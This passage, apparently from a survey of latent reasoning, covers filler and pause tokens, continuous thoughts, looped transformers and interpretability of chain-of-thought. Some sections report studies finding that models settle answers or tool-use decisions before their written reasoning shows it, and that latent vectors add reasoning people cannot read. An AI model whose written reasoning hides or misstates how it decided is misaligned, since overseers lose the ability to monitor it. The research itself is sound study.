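Injecting mistakes tests whether a problem makes a model more likely to write "wait". To test whether the word then affects what the model does, researchers can stop it just before a "wait" and sample many continuations, some starting with that word and others with a neutral one. If the same share of both groups abandons the current approach, the word itself has no effect on that choice at that point, even if it reliably appears where the model is about to change approach.

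## Filler tokens and continuous thoughts

Replacing a single token, such as "wait", with a neutral word tests what that token contributes. Researchers have also tested chains made entirely of neutral tokens, such as a row of dots, which are called filler tokens or pause tokens. If a model answers better after the dots, the likely source is the extra computation at their positions, since the dots have no useful content. Unlike filler tokens, continuous thoughts feed the network's results back into it, as vectors instead of words.

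| Between question and answer | Adds positions to compute at | Returns a result from the last layer to the first |
|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | Yes | No |
| Continuous thoughts | Yes | Yes, as a vector |
| Written tokens | Yes | Yes, as one token at a time |

### Dots in place of a chain

In early tests, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, two commercial models from 2023, did no better on standard benchmarks with filler than when they answered immediately. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small four-layer transformers on two artificial tasks to test whether transformers can't use filler at all or the commercial models had just never learned to.

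In the first task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to a multiple of ten in every column. For 05, 75, 22 and 13 the answer is yes, because the last three add up to 10 in both columns. A chain of thought for this task goes through every pair of strings and writes down its sum, ignoring carries. The first two strings give 70, the first and third give 27, and so on. It also marks any pair that a third string completes. The pairs don't depend on each other, so a network can also process them all at once, using one dot's position for each pair. One layer adds each pair, the next checks whether another string completes it, and the answer position checks whether there was a match at any dot.

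With lists of six three-digit strings, the networks learned the task with or without dots. With twelve strings, accuracy was 100% with dots and 66% without, which is close to guessing, even though the networks without dots trained for five times as long. To check that a trained network used the dots to compute its answer, Pfau and colleagues froze it and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. The network reached 98% accuracy with 60% of the dots. It makes sense that it didn't need them all, because the researchers supplied about n² dots for n strings and there are only about half as many pairs.

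In the second task, the network counts pairs of strings that add up to a multiple of ten in every column, but the researchers first shift every digit by an amount that depends on a code at the end of the input. The network processes the strings before it reaches the code, and it can't go back. The filler here repeats the strings after the code. In the best of five runs, accuracy was 93.6% with this filler, 95.1% with a chain of thought and 78.7% with neither. Zou and Tang's models had the same limitation when the reasoning came after a long text, and it is one reason repeating a question might help.

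Networks had difficulty learning to use the dots. The successful 3SUM networks trained on an equal mixture of dot sequences and written chains for the same pairs. When Pfau and colleagues trained networks on dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 strings stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than without dots. They also tried serial written chains, which check a triple's next column only if the previous one added up correctly. In eight of nine runs, the network learned nothing from these chains that it could use with dots, and in the ninth it barely used the dots. Most reasoning that people write is serial in this way, so ordinary text may be poor training for using filler.

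### More width at the same depth

The dots are the same whatever the network computes, so it can process them all in a single forward pass. Nothing returns a result from the last layer to the first, so a 30-layer network with 100 dots still has a longest chain of only 30 dependent layers. A polynomial number of dots makes the equivalent circuit larger but not deeper, so the problems it can solve remain in TC0. (This assumes that the number of dots is fixed in advance. A network that could choose when to stop might store a result in the number of dots.)

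The online essay *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* compares adding filler to making a model's layers bigger, and writing a chain of thought to adding more layers. A reply points out that filler may still help with serial problems. Suppose a 30-layer model needs four layers for each step of a problem, but only three if it can spread the work over many positions. With filler, it can then fit ten steps into a forward pass instead of seven.

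A network can also use width in place of depth by working out the next step for every possible result of the current one, then discarding the branches it doesn't need. This quickly becomes impractical, because six steps with ten possible results each require a million branches.

### The exact power of padding and looping

Pfau and colleagues left open whether filler lets a transformer solve every problem in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that transformers with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in a strict version of TC0, which requires the circuits to be especially easy to describe. The theorem assumes averaging hard attention and about log n bits of precision, where n is the input length.

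The proof relies on a known result that every problem in this class corresponds to a logical formula about positions in the input. One such formula is "there are positions i and j such that i comes before j, i holds a 1 and j holds a 0". It has two variables, so for the string 1011 the network gets 4² = 16 filler tokens, one for each pair of positions. The token for positions 1 and 2 looks up their symbols, 1 and 0, and records "true". Each token then averages over the four tokens with the same i. For i = 1 the average is 1/4, and an average above 1/8 means at least one j meets the conditions. A second round of averaging checks whether any i has such a j.

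"For all" works the same way with a threshold of 7/8, and "for a majority of pairs" with a threshold of 1/2. A formula with k variables takes n^k filler tokens for an input of length n, so three variables and an input of length 1,000 require a billion tokens. The number of layers depends only on how deeply the formula is nested.

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, reach TC0 with a different construction. They give the network one pause token for each gate and each wire of a circuit, and two layers for each level of gates. The number of layers therefore limits the depth of the circuit, whereas a chain of thought can evaluate a circuit of any depth by writing the value of one gate per token.

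London and Kanade also show that transformers with a constant number of bits of precision can solve exactly the problems in AC0 if they have polynomially many pause tokens. Transformers without pause tokens can solve strictly fewer, because circuits of some fixed polynomial size can simulate them and some problems in AC0 need larger circuits. This argument allows a different network for each input length. For transformers with log n bits of precision, London and Kanade could not prove that pause tokens add anything, because nobody has strong enough lower bounds for TC0 circuits.

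Parity again shows that we can infer little about training from these theorems. London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers on strings of 20 to 300 bits. When trained only on labels for the final answer, no network did better than guessing at any length, with or without pause tokens. They then added labels at the pause tokens, with the jth label marking whether the string contains at least j ones. For 1011, these labels are 1, 1, 1, 0. Networks trained with these labels did best, while networks without pause tokens did no better than guessing by 100 bits, even when trained with running parities as labels.

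Amiri and colleagues prove that under unique hard attention, where each head reads a single position, the number of dots needed to compute parity grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the string, whereas a written chain only has to grow linearly. In their experiments with ordinary softmax transformers, adding dots also didn't let the models train successfully on longer strings. London and Kanade's networks did better with pause tokens, but those networks were trained with labels that spelled out the intermediate tests.

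Looping adds the depth that filler lacks. A looped transformer, as Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, define it, applies the same block of layers F repeatedly to its own vectors:

h_(r+1) = F(h_r)

With polynomial padding and a number of loops proportional to log^d n, for d of at least 1, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC^d. This class is like TC0, except that the depth of the circuits may grow like log^d n:

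| Loops | For n = 1,000 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number | The same at any length | TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | TC1, which includes finding paths through one-way links |
| Proportional to log² n | About 100 | TC2 |
| Any fixed power of log n | | NC, the problems with fast parallel algorithms |

Ten or so written tokens leave a transformer in TC0, so by this measure ten loops add much more power than ten tokens. To find paths, a parallel method can first find all pairs of points two links apart, then four, then eight, so ten rounds cover paths of 1,024 links. A chain of thought of polynomial length can solve every problem in P, but these loops can't, even with padding, unless P equals NC.

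Le and colleagues warn against crediting every such result to depth. In one construction, a looped transformer reproduces m written steps in m loops, but it also uses m extra positions, wider vectors and more attention heads. Results from trained models are mixed. A 12-layer block applied twice scored 34.3 on mathematical word problems, against 29.3 for an ordinary 24-layer network trained on the same amount of data, but it was worse at predicting text in general.

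### What recent models gain from filler

Models released since 2025 do benefit from filler, without special training to use it. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) had models answer fairly easy competition problems without writing out reasoning first. Adding filler before the answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51%. Removing the prompt's explanation of the filler made little difference, with accuracy still at 50.4%.

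Greenblatt found that repeating the problem also helps. According to MacCormick's *Summary of Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kelman and Matias of Google Research reported in December 2025 that repeating the prompt helped all seven models they tested without reasoning. The size of the gain varied widely.

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested models on questions that chain facts together, such as which element has the atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-fact questions and 34% of three-fact questions without written reasoning. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that the 34% was measured with 300 counting tokens and that the model scored 18% without them.

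Brauer and colleagues tested open models, whose activations they could examine. The tasks were to add a number to a fact (Mozart's age at death plus 93), add two facts, name the last letter of something the model had to identify first, and solve chains of equations such as ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? Accuracy without and with filler was:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
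|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54% → 72% | | |
| Two facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% | 39% → 48% |
| Last letter | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% | |
| Equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% | 31% → 46% |

The researchers suppressed the written reasoning of Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model. Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, but scrambled sequences helped less, and filler before the question did not help. Qwen 3 480B, another large model, gained slightly on the letter task and nothing on addition.

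At least part of the gain from filler comes from computation at the dots, though filler may also help by making a prompt look like one that calls for a careful answer. To test whether the dots hold information about the particular question, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They ran the model on one question but replaced the cached activations at the dots with those from the other. The other question's answer rose from about 96th place among the model's predictions to 11th, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

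The equations look serial. In the example, the model has to get from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. But the gain from filler may come from helping the model use the depth it already has, rather than from adding serial depth, since the model has about 60 layers for four operations and sometimes succeeds without filler. The activations are consistent with this. Without filler, the intermediate values appear at the answer position, with the earlier values in lower layers. With 25 dots, they appear in the same order of layers, but spread over the dots. When the model writes out its steps, each value appears just before the model writes it. Brauer and colleagues caution that this comparison is a visual average on a single task.

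Filler tokens can't help with a problem whose shortest solution needs more dependent steps than the network's layers can perform. None of these tasks comes near that limit, so the results provide little evidence about long serial reasoning.

### Feeding back a vector

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". In latent mode, the network takes the vector from the last layer after each forward pass and uses it directly as the input at the next position, instead of choosing a token. After a number of these steps, it returns to language mode and writes text. Like a written token, the vector carries a result back to the first layer, so each step adds serial depth. The vector can also hold far more information, since 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each make 65,536 bits, compared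 with about 17 for a token. But a person can't read the vector directly, so continuous thoughts may also increase a model's opaque serial depth.

Training starts from ordinary written chains of thought. At each stage, the researchers replace one more written step with one or more continuous thoughts. The loss covers only the remaining text, so it trains the network to produce continuous thoughts that help predict what comes next, but doesn't directly train it to compress the removed steps into them.

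A vector could also hold several branches of a search at once. Suppose a model is looking for a route from A, which has links to B and C. If the model writes a token, it has to choose one of them, but a vector can be the sum of the vectors for B and C. At the next step, the model can look up the links from both and add together the vectors for all the points two links from A. The number of steps depends on the length of the route, not on the number of dead ends. Zhu et al. and Gozeten et al. published theoretical analyses of this idea in 2025.

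Soft Thinking, which *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes alongside Coconut, feeds back a mixture of token vectors weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If the model gives B a probability of 60% and C 40%, the next input is 0.6 times the vector for B plus 0.4 times the vector for C. Researchers disagree about whether a trained model then follows both branches. Wu and colleagues argued in 2025 that models using this method still follow a single line of reasoning.

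### Depth against size

Xu and Sato compare written and latent reasoning on dependency graphs like the one for the largest path sum in a grid. A written chain works out one value per token, so its number of steps is proportional to the size of the graph. A latent method can compute all the values at the same depth together, so its number of steps is proportional to the graph's depth. The 100-by-100 grid takes about 10,000 written steps or about 199 latent ones. This holds for both Coconut and looped transformers, but their vectors have to be wide enough for all the values, so the width may grow with the size of the graph.

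With about log^k n latent steps, vectors of polynomial width, and log n bits of precision, a model can solve exactly the yes-or-no problems in TC^k. With the same number of written steps, it can solve only problems in TC^(k−1). To prove the limit on written steps, Xu and Sato divide the chain into blocks of log n tokens. Each block can be computed in TC0, so the whole chain needs only log^(k−1) n constant-depth circuits in a row. If TC^(k−1) and TC^k differ, latent reasoning is strictly more powerful for the same number of steps.

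A looped transformer can take fewer steps without doing less computation, because it recomputes every position in each loop, while a model that writes tokens reuses its cache. Xu and Sato argue that the two have comparable waiting times because modern hardware handles a loop's parallel work efficiently.

One task in their experiments was to combine 64 operations in sequence, all of the same hard kind as the shuffles of five objects. Looped transformers were at chance with four loops and perfect with six, the number of rounds it takes to combine 64 operations in pairs. Written chains were at chance with 16 steps and perfect with 32. Another task was to decide whether a path connects two points in a network of size 32. Looped transformers reached 99% accuracy with six loops, while written chains reached 88% with 32 steps and 100% with 64. But Xu and Sato used looped transformers because they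 found Coconut harder to train, so these results don't show that trained continuous thoughts have the same advantage.

Written tokens have the advantage when a random choice is useful, as in approximate counting. Xu and Sato extend that result to sampling. Suppose a model should output one of the seven solutions to "(A and B) or (C and D)", each with equal probability. A is true in five of them, so the model should begin with "A is true" with probability 5/7. The model has to count solutions to get such probabilities right, so written tokens have the advantage in sampling too, under the same unproved assumption. When Xu and Sato trained models to produce random colourings of a network, the models with written chains sampled the valid colourings more evenly, while the looped model produced a small subset of them too often.

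### Which latent steps matter

Latent steps are vectors, so researchers can't edit their wording as they can with written steps. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (February 2026) instead replaced one latent step at a time with a vector of zeros and let the model recompute everything after it. They studied Coconut and CODI. CODI trains a model to match the internal vectors of another model that writes out its reasoning. The underlying models were small, with at most four billion parameters, and each used six latent steps.

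On grade-school mathematics, removing one step changed the answer in around 10 to 20% of cases, or more, for several models. On commonsense questions, the figure was mostly below 10%. Some steps mattered more than others, and in several settings the middle ones mattered most. Coconut models were generally more sensitive than CODI models, and stronger underlying models were less sensitive than weaker ones. These rates count every changed answer, whether or not the new answer was wrong. The vector of zeros that replaced a removed step is also an unusual input, so some answers may have changed for that reason rather than because information was missing.

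The researchers also stopped the models early and had them answer from the latest step. Of the commonsense questions the models could solve, they solved most within the first few steps, while their mathematics results often kept improving up to the sixth. A problem counts as solved from the first step that gives the right answer, even if a later step gives a wrong one, so the measured share of solved problems can never fall with more steps.

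Li and colleagues tested whether information moves through the steps in order by changing one step and measuring how much this shifted the model's predictions at each later step. In models that wrote out their reasoning, each step mainly influenced the next. In the latent models, much of the influence skipped steps, and in Coconut it often went straight from an early step to the last. The results aren't fully comparable, because the researchers represented each written step only by the vector at its final token.

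Continuous thoughts add serial depth only if each step builds on the one before. If early steps feed directly into the last step, the model may be using some of its latent steps much like filler tokens, as extra places to compute in parallel. The experiment doesn't establish this, since a weak influence between neighbouring steps could still carry essential information.

Li and colleagues also looked for competing answers in the vectors. They chose yes-or-no questions that the same model sometimes answered "yes" and sometimes "no", and at each step they recorded the smaller of the two answers' probabilities. This value is near 0.5 when the two answers are about equally likely and near zero when the model strongly favors one. When they scored the answers in the model's usual format, the value was low from the first step. When they read the vectors through a separate prompt, it was much higher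 and fell only at the last step. The model's apparent uncertainty therefore depends on how it is measured. Even the higher values don't show that the model is searching two branches at once, because a model following a single line of reasoning can also give both answers substantial probability before it finishes.

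## What has been found inside trained networks

A transformer with suitable weights can run a finite automaton in its chain of thought, but a trained network may produce the same text by some other method. Researchers have two main ways to investigate which method a network uses. Activation patching copies internal activations from a run on one input into a run on another. If the second run's answer shifts towards the first run's, the network uses information in those activations. Probing trains a small classifier to predict something, such as the automaton's current state, from a network's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information in a readable form, but the network may not use it.

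### Iteration heads

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained small transformers on tasks where, as in a finite automaton, each state depends only on the previous state and the next input symbol. The text contains the input, an end-of-input marker, and then one state per token. They predicted that a two-layer network would learn to write each state as follows:

1. The first attention layer finds the marker. The network subtracts the marker's position from its own to work out which symbol comes next.
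2. The second attention layer fetches that symbol.
3. The last feed-forward block combines the symbol with the previous state, which is the token at the current position.

For the parity of 1011, the marker is at position 5. The network writes the third state from position 7, which holds the second state, 1. It computes 7 − 5 + 1 = 3, fetches the third bit, 1, and writes 0. This circuit finds the bit using position codes, whereas the hand-built automaton counts the tokens it has written.

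Cabannes and colleagues found the attention part of the circuit, which they call an iteration head, in networks trained on strings of up to 32 symbols. The first layer attended almost entirely to the marker and the second to the next symbol to be processed, whatever the symbols were. Accuracy stayed perfect when the researchers removed all other attention, but fell to near chance when they removed either of these two links. They also trained a network to copy its input, then retrained only its last feed-forward block on parity. It reached 100% accuracy within 20 passes through the data, so the lookup works for more than one update rule.

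Whether an iteration head emerges depends on the size of the network and the task. The subtraction is hard to learn with narrow vectors, and some networks avoided part of it. Their first layer also copied each symbol to the next position, so the second layer only had to find every other position. Networks trained from scratch took about 1,000 passes to learn parity. Those first trained for 200 passes on a different rule (multiply the state by the new symbol and add 1, modulo 11) had already formed the head, and they learned parity in fewer than 300 passes in total. Cabannes and colleagues suspect that parity is harder to start with because the order of its bits doesn't matter, so many circuits can solve it and they pull the weights in different directions.

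A one-layer transformer also learned to write correct running parities, although it has no second layer to fetch the input symbol. So even in a tiny network, a correct chain doesn't prove that an iteration head produced it. Pan and colleagues describe the head as attending to the model's own output, such as "Step 4" when writing "Step 5". But in the original circuit, the head fetches input symbols and doesn't need to fetch the previous state.

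### An automaton in a trained transformer

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, studied a larger network, the size of GPT-2 small, on three harder tasks. Each has 60 states and 60 possible inputs:

| Task | Each input is | Does order matter? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | A number to add modulo 60 | No | TC0 |
| A4×Z5 | An even shuffle of four objects and a number to add modulo 5 | Yes | TC0 |
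| A5 | An even shuffle of five objects | Yes | NC1-complete |

A shuffle is even if an even number of swaps can produce it. The researchers trained a transformer to write every state and compared it with a plain transformer, three transformer variants (looped, recurrent and with pause tokens), two recurrent networks, and two state-space models, S4 and Mamba. All had the same depth and width. The models without a chain trained on the same state labels, as in the "hint" condition of Li, Liu and colleagues.

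The transformer with a chain learned all three tasks at every length tested, as did an LSTM, an older recurrent network. The three transformer variants handled longer inputs than the plain transformer but failed on still longer ones. The models confined to TC0 failed to learn A4×Z5 at some lengths even though the task is in TC0, another case where a model's expressive power did not predict what it could learn.

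A high score could still come from a shortcut that uses the input but not the written states. To test this, the researchers divided the possible inputs into subsets, such as numbers below 30 and numbers from 30 up. Each training sequence used inputs from only one subset, while the test sequences mixed them. Any subset is enough to reach all 60 states, so only the mixtures were new. The transformer with a chain still scored perfectly, but the LSTM did not. This rules out shortcuts that depend on familiar patterns in the input, though Zhang, Du and colleagues acknowledge that others remain possible.

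They then used activation patching on A5. The feed-forward blocks had by far the largest effects, and individual attention heads had little effect. The first block mattered at the position of the new input, and the late blocks mattered at the last position, where the network predicts the next state. The researchers also converted each late block's output directly into scores for the possible next tokens. The last block, MLP11, accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct state's score. This figure measures the block's direct contribution to the score and doesn't show what would happen if the block were removed.

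Next they looked at single neurons. There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations of input and previous state, and exactly 60 of them lead to any given next state. For each neuron, the researchers took the 60 combinations where it contributed most and compared them with the 60 that lead to a particular state. They assigned the neuron to that state if at least 12 matched, where chance would give about one:

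| Feed-forward block | Neurons assigned to a state |
|---|---|
| MLP11 (last) | 90.0% |
| MLP10 | 79.6% |
| MLP9 | 38.7% |

Twelve out of 60 is a lenient threshold, but 15.5% of the neurons in MLP11 matched perfectly. To test whether the groups of neurons behave like the states of an automaton, the researchers took pairs of prompts and compared their sets of active neurons, N and N′:

overlap = |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|

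The overlap was close to 1 when both prompts led to the same state and close to 0 when they led to different states. The overlap would not follow this pattern if the network had memorised each sequence separately. The researchers found the same structure on the other two tasks and in a network about six times as large.

This evidence is limited because any network that outputs the right state needs activity in its last layers that depends on that state, however it found the answer. The neurons show where the update ends up, but other tests are needed to establish that it starts from the written state.

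### Wrong states, missing states and longer inputs

One such test put a wrong state into the chain. The network still predicted the next state almost perfectly unless the wrong state was the latest one, in which case accuracy fell to 1.7%. The network therefore depends on the latest state and not on the earlier ones, as an automaton would. An automaton that followed the wrong state would score 0%, because in these tasks two different states never lead to the same next state on the same input. Random guessing among 60 states would score 1.7%, so the accuracy alone doesn't show that the network updated correctly from the wrong state.

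After training on chains with such errors, accuracy rose to 89.6%. The network had learned to attend one position further back, where its activations still contained the state it had originally computed. When the researchers blocked attention to that position in the last layer, a probe could no longer decode the correct next state. So in at least one trained network, a result is carried forward through the cached activations rather than the written token. Pan and colleagues describe this mechanism as highly robust to noise, but the network acquired that robustness only through training on noise.

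The researchers also trained networks on chains with some states left out. Probes found the next three states in the activations at a single position, with later states appearing in later layers. When the researchers suppressed the first of these states, the second disappeared too. The network was computing the missing states one after another in its layers.

The clearest failure was on longer inputs. A transformer trained on sequences of up to 20 inputs was 99% accurate at length 20, 87% at 22, 24% at 24 and 0% at 30. The LSTM was 100% accurate at all these lengths. An automaton can process inputs of any length, so the transformer had learned the transitions but not the whole automaton. The failure may be in the lookup, since finding the next input gets harder as the text grows while the transition stays the same. Zhang, Du and colleagues did not determine the cause.

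It is unclear how far these results carry over to general language models. The small networks trained only on correct states, each a single token, so a network that could update the state was bound to do well. The results show that ordinary training can produce the machinery under those conditions. In most human writing, however, a state may take up a whole sentence, or the writer may leave it out. Pan and colleagues count the reliance on small models and synthetic data among the field's main weaknesses.

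### Large models that don't write the state

Written tokens would add little if a large model already updated a state internally as it processed text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks for such updates in pretrained models. Each prompt describes the contents of seven boxes, lists objects being added, removed or moved, and ends with an unfinished sentence about one box. If the model kept a running record, its internal state should contain the location of every object by that point.

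CodeLlama-13B collects the relevant words in parallel once it has identified the box being asked about. It doesn't seem to apply the changes one by one, either from word to word or from layer to layer. Probes at the last word located fewer than 30% of the mentioned objects, where chance is about 12%. Other probes, which only classified whether an object was in that box, were nearly 90% accurate, where chance is 50%. The box's earlier contents did not show up in earlier layers. To handle a removal, the model tags the object as unlikely everywhere, which leads to predictable mistakes. Tang and colleagues suspect that models can work this way because the text names every object, so retrieval is usually enough.

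In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) compared the same model with and without written reasoning. The prompt gave the initial lock status of several files and later listed which locks had changed, without giving the new status. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a random locked file gets a higher "locked" score than a random unlocked one (0.5 for guessing).

| Last status given in the text | Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | Qwen3-8B, own reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B, no reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B, own reasoning |
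|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changed since | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Now out of date | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to repeat the outdated status. Much of the updating happened in its written reasoning, as one would expect from the theory. Reasoning made Qwen3.5-9B's commands much safer but did not improve its answers about changed files. Patching helps explain how commands can improve when answers do not. In prompts without reasoning, the answer about a lock and the choice of command depended on different positions in the text. A state that can be read from the model may therefore not be the one that guides its next action.

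### What changes while a large model reasons

In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied seven versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 as they worked on puzzles, deductions and mathematics. They used the vector at the latest token as a stand-in for the model's whole internal state and trained probes to predict the correct answer from it.

Before the models wrote anything, the probes were right 60% of the time on hard yes-or-no logic puzzles and 65% of the time on mathematics, compared with 50% for guessing. Further training raised these scores by less than five points on most tasks and by up to 12 in mathematics, while the accuracy of the written answers rose by as much as 54 points. This is evidence against the idea that training mainly improves the first forward pass. However, some of the probes' accuracy comes from what the probes themselves learn.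 On one set of multiple-choice deductions, they reached 57% on a network with random weights, where guessing gives 25%.

During reasoning, the probes' accuracy changed steadily on reasoning tasks but stayed roughly flat on factual questions. For a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the probe's score before reasoning barely predicted whether the written answer to a math problem would be right (AUROC 0.57), but its score after reasoning predicted this well (0.90). So on these problems, the model wasn't just writing out an answer it already had.

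To find the cause of the change, the researchers gave one model different texts in place of its own chain. Rows of dots, repetitions of the question and reasoning about unrelated problems did not improve the probes' accuracy. When the researchers gave it another model's reasoning on the same problem, its activations came to resemble the other model's. In this test, the change depended on the content of the tokens rather than the extra positions. Pan and colleagues conclude the opposite from experiments with filler, suggesting that the meaning of the steps may matter less than computing time. The findings are consistent if filler helps only some models, and only on problems where they can do some of the work in parallel.

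A probe's task is easier late in a chain because the text may already contain the answer. *Why2Speak* (2026) warns that such a probe may detect only information copied from the model's own explanation. The study therefore establishes that content matters but does not identify the computation that uses it.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, propose a different explanation, in which worked examples in the prompt supply a template that narrows the choice of next token. They tested six models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, prompts that led a model to follow the template more often also gave higher accuracy, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.92. But some of the prompts came from other tasks, such as questions about sport, and an unsuitable prompt could lower both template-following and accuracy without one causing the other.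 A chain also made the models more certain of their next token. It reduced the number of active neurons on questions with open answers and increased it on questions with fixed options, so no single pattern of activity marks reasoning. These results are compatible with a state update, because a model can use a template to write its states.

### Several routes to one answer

Dutta and colleagues traced an answer backwards through Llama 2 in *How to think step-by-step* (2024). They started from the attention heads that write the answer, identified where each head reads and what information it finds there, and then looked for the earlier heads that had put it there. Pan and colleagues report that some parts of the model followed the written steps while others simultaneously worked towards an answer directly from the question, and that the two came together in later layers. This rules out a purely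 sequential account, at least for that model, because some information reaches the answer without passing through the steps.

The computation inside a single step can also be less orderly than it looks. Nikankin and colleagues found that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large number of simple detectors. For example, some neurons might favour results between 160 and 169, while others favour results that end in 2. Together they select 162 without any part of the network carrying a digit. This is evidence against a textbook algorithm inside the step, but not against state updates between steps. Each transition in the trained automaton is also the sum of contributions from many neurons.

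Circuit studies from 2026 also point to many overlapping parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) patches attention heads one generated token at a time. Switching off the important heads disturbed several functions, including keeping the reasoning on course, producing numbers, and separating the examples in the prompt from the actual problem. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) searches for the heads behind each part of a deduction, such as choosing a premise. Both studies leave out the feed-forward blocks, where the small networks made their updates. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) does find distinct stages, with the model retrieving facts as it needs them, but leaves open whether those stages persist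 when the model writes intermediate steps.

Activations may also contain a solution that never appears in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes an activation vector from a reasoning token and patches it into a prompt that asks only for the answer. Even vectors from chains that ended in a wrong answer can make the model give the right one.

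### Answers that probes can read early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict the answer that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS would eventually give. They compared the probes with a second language model that read the reasoning so far and reported whether it had settled on an answer. The table shows how differently the two improved as the reasoning went on, with 0 meaning that they improved at the same rate:

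| Model | MMLU-Redux (mostly recall) | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the recall questions, the probes could often predict the answer almost from the start, while the text still read as if the answer were undecided. Stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens at similar accuracy. On the science questions, the probes' accuracy started much lower and improved as the text progressed, and early stopping saved only up to 30%. Probes that used a single token failed nearly everywhere, and the successful ones combined information from all the text so far. In the small automaton, by contrast, one position is enough to read the state.

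Some of a model's decisions can be read from its activations before the first reasoning token. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict at that point whether a model would call an external tool. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction reversed the decision in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. The reasoning that followed often justified the new decision. In those cases the early signal influences the outcome, and the text doesn't show where the decision came from. But models don't always decide early. *Why2Speak* examines a model in which, until three quarters of the way through the reasoning, probes for the decision did no better than a classifier that saw only the text (an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68). At the end of the reasoning, the probes reached 0.976.

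A probe may also be detecting the next word instead of a decision. When a model considers several candidates, it has to represent each name just before writing it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained separate probes for the next candidate and the final answer, and applied both just before the model named a wrong candidate. On an artificial reasoning task, the probe for the next candidate was 96.6% accurate in Qwen3.5-4B. The probe for the final answer was 22.1% accurate, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. Its accuracy rose to 31.7% when the researchers added an artificial answer signal at a tenth of full strength, so the probe could detect such a signal.

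The order reversed when Qwen3-8B answered general-knowledge questions. The final answer was much easier to read than the next option, and it was readable before the model had mentioned any option. When the model went on to answer incorrectly, the probe gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12%. Han and colleagues can't identify the reason for the reversal because the model, task, positions and type of probe all changed together.

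They also patched Qwen3.5-4B on the artificial task, replacing the activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. The model then wrote the other candidate's name in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without patching. This exploratory experiment suggests that a model can write a different candidate's name without changing its final answer.

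## Testing the accounts by editing and deleting reasoning tokens

Editing a model's chain of thought is simpler than patching its activations, which requires access to the model's internals and a good guess about where to look. A researcher stops the model partway through its reasoning, changes or deletes something it has written, and lets it continue. If the written tokens store the state of the computation, inserting a false value should lead to a predictable false answer.

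### What a changed token should do

Take the chain 1, 4, 3, 9, which gives the largest path sum in a 2-by-2 grid. Its last step adds 5, the number in the final cell, to the larger of 4 and 3. If a model uses these numbers as stored values, an edit should change exactly the later results that depend on the edited number. If it works out the answer from the grid itself, or uses the tokens only as extra positions to compute at, it should still answer 9:

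| Edit | Answer if the model uses the written values | Answer if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 4 becomes 7 | 12 | 9 |
| 3 becomes 6 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 becomes 2 | 9 | 9 |

The last edit is useless as a test because both kinds of model would give the same answer.

If each step instead refines an estimate, as in gradient descent, changing a value should strongly affect the next estimate but barely affect the final one. If the chain is a search for a few hard steps, changing an easy step should barely alter the chance of success, while removing a hard one should undo most of the progress. These last two predictions concern probabilities, so testing them requires sampling many continuations of the same text.

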